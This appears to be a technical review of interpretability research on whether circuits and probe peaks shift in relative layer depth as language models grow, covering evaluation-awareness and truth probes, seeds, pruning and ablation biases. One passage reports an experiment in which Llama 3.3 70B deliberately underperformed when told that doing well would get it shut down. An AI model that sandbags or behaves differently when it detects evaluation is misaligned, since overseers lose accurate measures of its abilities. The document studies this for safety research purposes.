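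All of this is inferred from the stated method and holds only if the released code matches the description. The 7B result is some reason to doubt that it does. Its published depth of 0.56 is not a whole number of layers out of 28, since layer 15 would be at 0.54 and layer 16 at 0.57, but it does match 15/27, which comes from counting layers from 0 and dividing by $L-1$. If the 14B depth was calculated the same way, 0.021 would be 1/47, and the peak would come after one layer of processing instead of none. The 32B figure fits the stated formula better. Checking which activations the code reads for the 14B model would resolve this.

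In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) had already found the same early peak in Qwen2.5 32B, at layer 2, and one in Gemma 3 27B, at layer 3. They treated both as anomalies and left Qwen out of their main analysis, partly because of concerns that the models had seen benchmark data in training. In most of their other models, which range from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer was among the early-to-middle layers, and the layer patterns seemed to vary by model family.

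The agreement on the 32B model makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a quirk of the data, because both studies built their probes from the same kind of pairs and tested them on the same benchmark. Memorised test prompts are a less likely cause. When Manek gave each model the first 60% of a test question, no model reproduced the rest well, and all 11 predicted the test questions less well than those in a comparison set from the same benchmark.

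### How firm the other peaks are

An AUROC of 0.75 with 200 prompts of each kind has a standard error of about 0.024 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. Manek publishes no intervals for individual layers, so other layers may separate the prompts almost as well as the reported peaks.

Gemma 2 27B is the weakest case. Its probe reached an AUROC of 0.586 at its best layer, about three standard errors above chance. On the same test set, Nguyen and colleagues got 0.584 by sorting prompts by length and 0.598 by counting special characters. The probe's score is also the best of 46 layers. If the layers were independent, a useless probe would score this well in at least one of them about 6% of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but a signal this weak is still poor evidence of where the model represents evaluation awareness.

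The probe is also built on different text from the text it scores. The direction comes from answer tokens, where it may mostly separate "Yes" from "No", but the score averages over every token of an unrelated request. Manek warns against reading the sign of the score at face value. The sign does look odd, because the direction points towards evaluation, yet an AUROC above 0.5 means that deployment prompts score higher on it (unless values below 0.5 were flipped). If they weren't flipped, the search could also miss good layers, because a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the prompts better than one at 0.75 but could never be the peak. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance from 0.5 in either direction.

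Even a probe that works well may be detecting format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests of similar length. When chat requests were rewritten as benchmark questions, the layer-24 probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. It classified none of the evaluation prompts written as conversation correctly. Rewriting the chat requests in a formal tone had almost no effect. The probe had learned the format of benchmark questions, much of which is visible in the words and punctuation alone.

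Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and context, so that it could no longer use format to predict context. This probe recognised 98.6% of the conversational evaluation prompts at layer 8 and 99.5% at layer 31, counting from 0 in a 32-layer model. These prompts and the chat requests came from different datasets, so the probe may have learned other differences between the two. Still, it worked about equally well a quarter of the way up and at the last layer, so the result doesn't identify a particular depth to compare with another model's.

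### Truth probes in the same Qwen models

If information about a prompt were generally readable at earlier layers in larger models, other probes should show this too. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) probed seven sizes of Qwen2.5 for whether a statement is true. Their statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The false answer in each pair is true of someone else, so the individual words provide little evidence of whether a statement is true.

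The table sets their best layers beside the evaluation-awareness peaks. The relative depths for truth are calculated from the layer numbers.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for truth | Relative depth for truth | Relative depth for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
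| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | not tested |

The truth peaks look much more like stretching. The best layer ranges from 16 to 64, while its relative depth stays between 0.64 and 0.80. The two 28-layer models peak one layer apart despite a fivefold difference in parameters, and the 7B model peaks eight layers earlier than the 3B model, which has more layers. Larger models may peak slightly deeper, but the rank correlation is 0.57, well below the roughly 0.79 required for statistical significance with seven models.

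The results also differ at the first layer, where the truth probe was near chance, as it should be when the words alone don't reveal the label. Wu and Wei built their own datasets partly because a probe can read the label from the words in many public safety datasets. The jump to the first layers in the evaluation study may therefore be due more to its prompts than to model size.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), another study of truth probes, found that within a single model, probes for simple facts became almost perfect in early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for claims that require counting became accurate much later. One task seemed to need counting but followed the early pattern, which the study attributes to a shortcut. If a probe uses different cues in a large and a small model, its accuracy can peak at different depths even when both models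 do the harder computation at the same depth.

The exact layers where truth probes peak deserve less weight than the range they cover. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, on a set of factual questions, AUROC in its Llama and Qwen models stayed within 0.01 of the maximum from three-eighths of the depth onward. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the peak for Llama 3.1 8B was at block 14 on one dataset and block 28 on an easier synthetic one, where several late layers had perfect scores, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

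The LessWrong post *internal state control is a general property of llms* searches for each peak over the same 19 relative depths in every model, so that deeper models aren't more likely to show a high maximum just because they have more layers to search. This rule would be sensible for probes too.

### Readable information and used information

Manek suggests that small models detect tests from local cues, which become linearly separable only after a lot of processing. Larger models might instead encode evaluation more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from earlier layers. Manek is cautious about this because a probe shows only what can be recovered from a layer. A late peak could mean that the model computes the distinction late, or that it represents it earlier in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

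If the 14B peak really is at the embedding, this explanation can't apply to that model, because the residual stream can't represent a property of the whole prompt before any attention head has combined information from different tokens. The explanation is also hard to believe for the 32B model, where only one layer has run by the peak.

The models' own answers don't support a simple link between depth and use either. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models have the highest AUROCs in their family but score slightly below chance when asked directly. The larger Qwen models peak earlier and do better. The pattern reverses in Gemma 2, where the 2B model peaks late and answers best of all, while the 27B model peaks earlier and is close to chance. Llama 3.2 1B has the best probe of any model and an accuracy of 0.508, though only 60% of its replies were usable.

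Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly whether the probe direction affects behavior in Llama 3.3 70B, where their best probes were at layers 23 and 24 of 80. They told the model that it was being evaluated on dangerous knowledge and should answer badly to avoid being shut down, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe direction to the residual stream recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to tell the model that it was deployed and needn't worry about being shut down recovered 83%.

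The model could clearly respond to the information in that sentence, but steering along the probe direction had little effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model probably doesn't use this representation when it underperforms on purpose. The steering may also have been too weak, since they multiplied a unit-length direction by at most 1.

Activation patching would be a better test of whether the computation has moved. A researcher could patch activations between an evaluation prompt and a deployment prompt with the same format and nearly the same words, and find the layers where this changes the model's answer to "Is this a test?". The test requires models that can answer the question, which excludes Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B are the best available pair, although both answer only about 60% of the items correctly.

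## What else changes when a model gets bigger

A causal test on Qwen2.5 7B and 14B would still compare two models that differ in several ways. The 14B model has 20 more layers, a wider residual stream and more attention heads, and its training began from different random weights. Any of these differences could change a circuit's depth. Chance is the first explanation to consider, because a shift between two sizes means little unless it is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same size.

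### How far a circuit moves between training runs

The random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) requires, at minimum, that two circuits have the same function to count as the same. A match on the other four criteria described earlier, which include position, adds confidence but isn't required, so two circuits at different depths can count as the same if they do the same job.

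Trott names induction heads as a promising case, partly because, Trott says, they tend to occupy similar relative positions across models. Trott cites Olsson and colleagues for this claim, but their results don't fit it well. The heads' relative depth was much lower in their large models than in their small ones.

In the experiment on previous-token heads in Pythia, timing was far more consistent than position. The heads appeared around step 1,000 of training at every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves of attention against training step had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. But in Pythia 14M, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4 (counting from 1) depending on the seed, a relative depth of 0.50 or 0.67. For the 70M, 160M and 410M models, Trott plots the positions but doesn't state their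 spread in layers, and describes only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split while studying ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective shows whether the lamb is food or an animal, so they looked for heads that attend from the noun to the adjective. The head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia 14M seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

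This is probably not independent evidence. The adjective comes directly before the noun, so any strong previous-token head will score well. In the main release of Pythia 14M, the top head gave the adjective 76% of its attention on average, but when the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". The two studies also used the same nine seeds and may well have found many of the same heads.

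If a head is equally likely to be in layer 3 or layer 4 of a six-layer model, two runs will differ by 0.17 in relative depth about half the time. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise. With $n_S$ runs of the small model and $n_L$ of the large one, the standard error of the difference between their average relative depths is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_S^2}{n_S} + \frac{s_L^2}{n_L}}$$

where $s_S$ and $s_L$ are the standard deviations across seeds. An even split between two neighbouring layers of six gives a standard deviation of 0.083. With nine runs of each size and that spread in both, the standard error is 0.04, so a shift of more than about 0.08 would be unlikely to arise by chance. In a 24-layer model, the same one-layer uncertainty would give a standard deviation of only 0.02. Whether the spread stays at one layer or grows with the stack is an open question, and none of the studies of name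 movers or refusal heads described above supplies the figure for its own heads.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model with 2 to 12 layers, 50 times each for the shallower ones and 5 times each for the 12-layer ones. For every head in one run, they searched every layer of another run for the head with the most similar attention pattern. Most matches came from the same layer, but heads in the middle layers often had their best match in a neighbouring one.

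The middle layers also had the weakest matches. When Bali and colleagues searched for matches only within the same layer, average similarity in an eight-layer model was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which helps explain how whole layers can match across models while individual heads don't. These scores compare attention patterns, so a head could keep its function and still match poorly.

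### Which models have several seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the additional Pythia seeds for *PolyPythias*, making nine new versions of each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M. A new seed changes the starting weights and how the software packs documents into training batches. The seeds are therefore trained on different sequences of tokens, although Rivière and Trott describe the sequence as the same. The original Pythia models were all trained on their data in one order, so the spread between seeds may overstate how much chance contributes to a comparison among the original models.

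Two of the 410M runs had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual accuracy. A study of circuit position should check that its result holds when those runs are excluded.

The suite stops at 410M parameters. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses other repeated runs, including six of a 160M-parameter Pythia-style model and a set of retrained GPT-2 small and medium models. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained Llama 2 7B ten times but hasn't released the models. Outside researchers therefore have no comparable set of seeds for studying circuits found only in models with several billion parameters.

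In the original GPT-2 models, the negative mover heads of the name-tracking circuit are at a relative depth of 0.92 in GPT-2 Small and 0.83 in GPT-2 Medium. Finding these heads in the existing retrained versions would show whether this difference of 0.09 is more than chance.

### An earlier onset is not an earlier layer

Trott also reports that larger Pythia models have an "earlier onset" of attention to the previous token, meaning that the strongest head's attention begins to rise sharply at an earlier training step. Their attention also rises faster. A head that forms sooner in training could sit in any layer, so the result is not evidence that larger models do this computation nearer the input.

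In the same analysis, later layers paid less attention to the previous token on average. This result compares layers within a model, so it doesn't show whether the strongest heads move as models grow.

### Separating layers from parameters

Larger models usually have more layers, so a shift in a circuit's depth between sizes could come from the additional layers or from the additional parameters. Comparing certain pairs of open models can separate the two. The table gives the shapes of four Pythia pairs from Biderman and colleagues, with the smaller model first. Width is the number of values in the residual stream at each token. For a head halfway up the smaller model, the last three columns give the layer of its counterpart in the larger model under three hypotheses, counting layers from 1.

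| Pythia pair | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Fixed layer index | Stretching | Fixed distance from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1B | 24 and 16 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 16 and 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 1B and 1.4B | 16 and 24 | 2,048 in both | 8 and 16 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 410M and 1.4B | 24 in both | 1,024 and 2,048 | 16 in both | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 in both | 2,560 and 4,096 | 32 in both | 16 | 16 | 16 |

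The 410M and 1B models are the most informative pair because the larger one has fewer layers. If a circuit stretches, it should move from layer 12 in the 410M model to layer 8 in the 1B model, even though the parameter count more than doubles. If the parameter count also affected the circuit's position, the circuit would move away from layer 8. The two models share their training data, data order, tokenizer and learning rate, so they are about as closely matched as any released pair.

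The two pairs with equal layer counts can't distinguish the three hypotheses, but they are useful for finding effects of width. If a head's layer differs more between Pythia 410M and 1.4B than between seeds, the number of layers can't be the reason.

Researchers have already collected much of the data such a test needs. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models up to 2.8B, and Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in seven Pythia sizes. Neither study reports comparing depth between the 410M and 1B models. The closest result comes from Bhardia and colleagues, who studied number comparison in Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B, and stretching predicted the right layer for the strongest head.

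Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers. Several studies have measured both models, mainly to compare sizes in general, and their results are useful together. Layer numbering differs between studies but is the same within each row.

| What the study located | Study | Layer in 1.5B | Layer in 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe for truth | Wu and Wei | 18 | 19 |
| Layers begin to strengthen the stream | *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* | 20 | 20 |
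| Gap to the final prediction falls by half | Same study | 22 | 25 |
| Top name-tracking head | Venkatesh | 0 | 0 |
| Top factual-recall head | Venkatesh | 0 | 0 |
| Best probe for evaluation awareness | Manek | 27 | 15 or 16 |

Both a fixed layer index and stretching predict no movement, and four of the six rows show a move of at most one layer. The two rows from Venkatesh are weaker evidence, because removing first-layer attention may damage the model's processing of any text. The three-layer move in the third row is 11% of the total depth, and no one has measured how much this landmark varies between seeds.

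A change in the number of layers can't explain why the evaluation-awareness peak moves by 11 or 12 layers. Either the additional parameters moved it, or the peak layer is unreliable. The second explanation has more support, because the truth probes hardly moved between the same two sizes.

*The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) notes that Pythia's 14M, 31M and 70M models all have six layers, and *PolyPythias* includes ten runs of each. A researcher could test whether a fivefold increase in parameters moves previous-token heads away from layers 3 and 4. Six layers give only a coarse measure of depth, but this is the only case here with a fixed layer count and enough seeds to measure chance variation.

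### Training models of different shapes

A more direct method is to train models that have the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) did this with 20 million parameters and between 1 and 64 layers, using narrower layers in the deeper models. The 12-layer model, with a width of 384, had a test loss of 1.084, while the 48-layer model, with a width of 192, had a test loss of 1.078.

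The study is about loss, not circuits, but a similar series of models would suit a comparison of circuit depth well. The layer count rises fourfold while parameters and performance hardly change, so any change in a circuit's relative depth would have to come from the model's shape. However, each model has four heads per layer, so the deeper model has 192 heads and the shallower one has 48. Keeping the total at 48 would mean giving the deeper model one head per layer, which changes the architecture in another way.

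Bali and colleagues have some evidence from models of different shapes. They mapped heads from all their architectures in two dimensions, placing heads with similar activation patterns close together. Heads at similar relative depths clustered, and the researchers conclude that relative position shapes a head's role more than the absolute number of layers does. This favours stretching, at least in models with 2 to 12 layers. But the clustering was judged by eye, and a particular kind of head could still move some distance within or between clusters.

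### Width and the number of heads

A wider residual stream can hold more separate pieces of information, so a wider model might carry information through many layers where a narrower model would have to use it quickly. With more heads, several can contribute to the same computation. If those heads are in different layers, the computation no longer has a single depth.

Pythia 410M, for example, has 384 heads, 16 times as many as Pythia 14M. In their study of ambiguous words, Rivière and Trott ranked these heads on five measures, including how strongly they attend to the word that settles the meaning and whether they still do so in rearranged sentences. The top six were in layers 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 of 24, counting from 1, at relative depths between 0.04 and 0.25. The main head in Pythia 14M was at 0.50.

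That looks like a shift towards the input, and it is larger than the shifts between seeds of the 14M model. But in the same experiment, the layer whose activations best predicted human judgements of the words' meanings moved the other way, from layer 3 of 6 in the 14M model to the last layer of the 410M model. Someone who asked only where each model separates the meanings of "lamb" could therefore report a shift in either direction.

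The causal evidence for the heads in the larger model is also weak. Disabling the target heads did about 30 times less damage in the 410M model than in the 14M one, and in the last layer it did no more damage than disabling control heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads overlap with them in function, so the six heads may be only the most visible part of a more spread-out mechanism.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that produced them, found a related difference between Pythia 14M and 160M. In the smaller model, the heads' induction scores changed only slightly and mostly in the same direction. In the larger one, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger. If the heads that became stronger are in different layers from those that weakened, a change in training data could move the measured position of induction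 even if model size stays the same.

Open models allow a partial test. Pythia 410M and 1.4B have the same number of heads, as do 2.8B and 6.9B, so these pairs isolate width fairly well. But each head is also larger in the wider model, with 128 dimensions instead of 64 in the first pair and 128 instead of 80 in the second. No Pythia pair changes only the number of heads. Bali and colleagues trained versions with 8 and 16 heads per layer at several depths, and these models are small enough for others to train again.

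Attention design may also affect where a circuit forms, separately from model size. The compressed keys and values in the model from *Through the Bottleneck* may have confined its induction heads to one layer. Within Pythia, however, attention design doesn't vary.

### Training tokens

Circuits can move during training, as the name-moving behaviour in Pythia 160M did, so two models whose training stopped at different points may differ in circuit depth for that reason alone. Pythia controls for this better than most suites because Biderman and colleagues trained every size on about 300 billion tokens. By contrast, the Gemma Team reports training the 2B Gemma 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, the 9B on 8 trillion and the 27B on 13 trillion.

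Models trained on the same number of tokens are still not at the same stage of training. Pythia 70M was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and Pythia 6.9B on about 43. van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size they trained except 410M, and that it fell most in the smallest models. Comparing final checkpoints can therefore mean comparing a small model that is past its peak accuracy with a large one that is still improving.

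To match the ratio instead, a researcher would have to stop training Pythia 70M at 43 tokens per parameter, which is 3 billion tokens, or around step 1,450. Its induction heads would only just have formed, and it would still lack the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt saw at around step 16,000.

To get around this, a researcher can use the released checkpoints to plot a head's relative depth against training step for each size and see whether the two curves ever meet. If the large model's circuit is deeper at every checkpoint after both circuits have formed, differences in training length are an unlikely cause. Learning rate could still be a cause, since the 70M model's is about eight times the 6.9B model's. The way a model reaches its final size can matter too, as Kapl and colleagues' grown models show.

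### Distilled and pruned models

Small models are often derived from larger ones. The Gemma Team distilled Gemma 2 2B and 9B from a larger model by training them to match its next-token probabilities, but trained the 27B model on the text alone. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of it), then trained them further using the outputs of the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models.

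Distillation trains a model to match only its teacher's outputs, so it doesn't directly push the model to copy the teacher's layers. Its effect on depth could be small, but in Gemma 2 only the 2B and 9B models were distilled. Manek's evaluation-awareness peak is near the output in those two models and much earlier in the 27B. Because the training method also differs between these models and the 27B, size isn't the only possible explanation for the shift. Frank's comparison of refusal heads avoids this particular problem because it uses the 2B and 9B models.

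Pruning is more serious because the smaller model inherits layers from the larger one. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16. Suppose a head is in layer 8 of the 8B model, counting from 1, at a relative depth of 0.25. If engineers remove every odd-numbered layer, the head ends up in layer 4 of 16, still at 0.25, and the result looks like stretching. If they remove layers 13 to 28, the head stays in layer 8, now at 0.50, and the result looks like a fixed layer index. Either finding would be due to the engineers' choice of layers to remove, unless later training moved the head.

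The shared parent also weakens comparisons between the two small Llama models. Their evaluation-awareness peaks are at similar relative depths, and Shah and Khosla found a clearer layer order in them than in the Qwen2.5 pair. Common ancestry could explain both results. The Pythia models avoid this problem because each was trained on the text separately.

### Tokenizer

A tokenizer can change how many steps a task takes. A model that splits "Dursley" into three tokens has to combine them before it can recall anything about him. Whatever its size, it might therefore recall a fact about him a layer or two deeper than a model with a single token for the name.

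The Pythia models share a tokenizer, and so do the Qwen2.5 models that Csordás and colleagues compared, so tokenization does not differ within either set. To compare models from different families, researchers can limit the test to names that are a single token in both vocabularies, much as Choe and colleagues did with their subjects. However, such names tend to be common, and a circuit may handle rare names differently.

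### Instruction tuning

Developers usually release both a base model and an instruct model trained from it. Tuning can change the later layers, as Wolfram and Schein found in Gemma 2 9B, so a circuit could seem to be at different depths in a base model and an instruct model of the same size.

Comparing instruct versions with each other is better but not sufficient, since tuning may move a circuit further in one size than in the other. Families such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 offer both versions at several sizes, so a researcher can measure this directly. With $d$ for the circuit's relative depth and $S$ and $L$ for the small and large models, the difference is

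$$\Delta = \left(d_{L,\text{instruct}} - d_{L,\text{base}}\right) - \left(d_{S,\text{instruct}} - d_{S,\text{base}}\right)$$

A $\Delta$ near zero means tuning moved the circuit by about the same amount in the small and large models. If the circuit is 0.3 deeper in the large instruct model than in the small one and $\Delta$ is also 0.3, the circuit is at the same relative depth in both base models, and the whole difference appeared during tuning.

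This check works for facts, names and numbers, which base models can handle. It is much harder to do for refusal, because a base model may have no refusal circuit to locate. Pythia is the suite that controls the most other variables, but its released models are base models, so it is a poor place to test Frank's claim. The model families that do refuse requests leave more of those variables uncontrolled.

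## How locating methods can mistake scale for a shift in depth

Two models with the same training data, tokenizer and tuning can still appear to have a circuit at different depths if the locating method behaves differently in each. With $d$ for a circuit's true relative depth, $b$ for the method's error, and $S$ and $L$ for the small and large models, the measured shift is

$$(d_L + b_L) - (d_S + b_S) = (d_L - d_S) + (b_L - b_S)$$

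A method's error cancels out in the comparison if it is the same in both models. But if the method places a circuit 0.1 too deep in the small model and 0.3 too deep in the large one, the circuit will appear to shift by 0.2 even though it hasn't moved. Few studies have measured whether a method's error changes with model size.

### Direct attribution and the last layers

Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect that a component has through later ones, so an S-inhibition head gets almost no credit, while late components get a lot. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that, in one model, direct attribution credited the later half of the layers with about twice the contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 top-ranked components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

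*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) shows the same gap between the layers that work out an answer and those that write it. Attention before layer 40 contributed little or nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", and layers 45 to 75 contributed most. According to the paper, the model probably still processes the instruction to lie before layer 40, because the later layers seem mainly to write the output.

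This bias could easily grow with model depth. If the heads that write the answer were always in the third-to-last layer, direct attribution would place the circuit at 0.83 in a 12-layer model and 0.98 in an 80-layer one, even if every earlier stage kept its relative depth. Neither study compares model sizes, so nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. This possible bias is a reason not to use direct attribution to choose which heads to test, as Frank did for most of the refusal models.

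### What zeroing a head does to the rest of the model

Before a model turns the residual stream into token scores, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what this does to the correct token's logit when no other component responds:

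$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the head is removed, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, removing the head raises the logit by 0.07, which makes a useful head look harmful.

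Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M. For another head in that layer, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Rescaling had its largest effect in later layers, so it can flatten the late part of an ablation profile and make a circuit appear to be in earlier layers than it is.

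Zeroing can also give later components inputs outside their normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors substituting average outputs or outputs from other prompts, which removes only the information that varies across a dataset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needs more components to maintain its performance when zeros replace everything outside it. A circuit's measured depth changes with its size, so the choice of replacement values alone can change the measured depth.

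No replacement value is safe in every model. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations with zeros did less damage than replacing them with averages. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used averages in several language models and compared groups of heads with random groups of the same size. Removing the random group reduced the measured behaviour by 2.9% in Pythia 2.8B but by 63.5% in GPT-Neo, and by 97.1% in GPT-Neo when the random heads came from the same layers as the real group. The paper links this to GPT-Neo's residual stream, where one dimension accounts for 43% of the variance. A 60% drop after ablating a group of heads would therefore be strong evidence that the group matters in Pythia 2.8B, but almost no evidence of that in GPT-Neo.

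Activation patching has a milder form of the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched activations also often fall outside the model's natural range and can switch on pathways that are normally inactive.

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size. Zeroing a single head might disturb a small model more than a large one, since one head of 144 supplies a larger share of the residual stream than one of 1,024. If so, general damage would distort the small model's profile more, but this is a guess.

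### Backup heads repair more in smaller models

Rushing and Nanda measure how much other components make up for a removed head, which they call self-repair, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in several model families and sizes, mainly in later layers, and the amount varies widely from one token to the next. Self-repair didn't seem to occur for previous-token and induction heads, though the paper describes this evidence as anecdotal. An ablation profile may therefore peak at a head that later components don't compensate for, even if a later head contributes more.

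Rushing and Nanda point out that this rarely changes which heads belong to a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. It is a bigger problem for identifying the peak layer, which depends on how those few heads rank.

Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one alone. In that ranking, a random one of the eight known backup heads placed above a random other head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. When the three main name movers were removed first and heads were ranked by a score based on how much their importance grew, the figure was 94%.

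Self-repair is also the one bias with good measurements across sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the name-tracking task in six Pythia models from 410M to 12B. They zeroed the heads that attend to the right name and raise its score, then split the result into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that was removed, and $H$ is the harm that reached the output. $R$ is the repair from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the right name's score but lower it less once its support weakens. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ comes from the final rescaling. The table compares the smallest and largest models. The 12B model's repair is calculated from the other two figures.

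| Measurement | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed (logits) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair (logits) | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Harm at the output (logits) | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model, as a share of the logit difference | about 25% | about 5% |
| Share of the removed contribution left after suppression relaxes | about 27% | nearly 90% |
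| Share of that remainder offset by other heads (separate test, 0.8 logits removed) | about 80% | about 9% |

Removing the same amount of direct support slightly improved the 410M model's answer but clearly worsened the 12B model's. The change with model size wasn't perfectly gradual. Other heads made up for most of the remaining loss of support in the three smallest models, but only about a tenth of it in models of 2.8B and above.

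Stronger repair in the small model can make the circuit appear to shift towards the output as models grow. Suppose that both models have name movers at relative depth 0.8 that contribute 0.5 logits, and S-inhibition heads at 0.6 whose removal lowers performance by 0.3 logits, with no repair. With the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured for name movers, ablating them raises performance by about 0.05 logits in the small model and lowers it by about 0.38 in the large one. Ablation then does the most damage at depth 0.6 in the small model and 0.8 in the large one, although the heads are at the same relative depths in both. This bias doesn't necessarily affect the result of every comparison, since Venkatesh found the top name-tracking head halfway up both Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B.

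Suppression also affects readings at intermediate layers. Gupta and colleagues converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value and then fell, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it was highest at the output. A researcher who located the circuit at the layer with the strongest preference would conclude that it moves to the last layer in the larger models. The more likely cause is that the larger models suppress the name less.

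The word "backup" may be misleading here. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that apparent self-repair comes largely from components that already oppose the answer in the intact model. On the name-tracking task, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were of this kind. This explanation fits the copy-suppression heads well, but in Gupta and colleagues' accounts, a good deal of the repair also came from heads outside that group.

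The choice of score can determine whether repair is visible. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), two measures of the same ablation in Pythia 1B differed 25-fold. The ablation clearly lowered the correct token's logit but barely raised the loss. The two measures agreed more closely in OLMo 1B, which is about the same size, so something other than model size explains this difference.

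### Gradient estimates of patching

The simplest gradient-based estimate of patching, attribution patching, multiplies the change in an activation, $\delta$, by the gradient of the score $M$ and treats the relationship as a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$E = \big[M(a+\delta) - M(a)\big] - \nabla_a M \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

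where $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation $a$ moves, and $\Phi$ is a smaller remainder. They found that most of the error comes from how the layers after the component respond, not from the component itself. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) helps narrow down the cause. Removing the normalization steps from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate, so the error must come mostly from other non-linear parts.

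The error varies by layer. On the name-tracking task in Pythia 410M, Zhang and Wang's estimate of unreliability was highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24. They place the circuit in those same layers, so that is where a study of depth most needs accurate values.

In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 (counting from 0) ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit made of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would leave it out. Since the head is at relative depth 0.42, omitting it would make the circuit look deeper.

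*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found the opposite bias in robot-control models. For several kinds of changed input, the estimates were reasonably accurate in early layers but too low in later ones. In another model, the estimates had no significant correlation with patching results ($r$ = 0.09).

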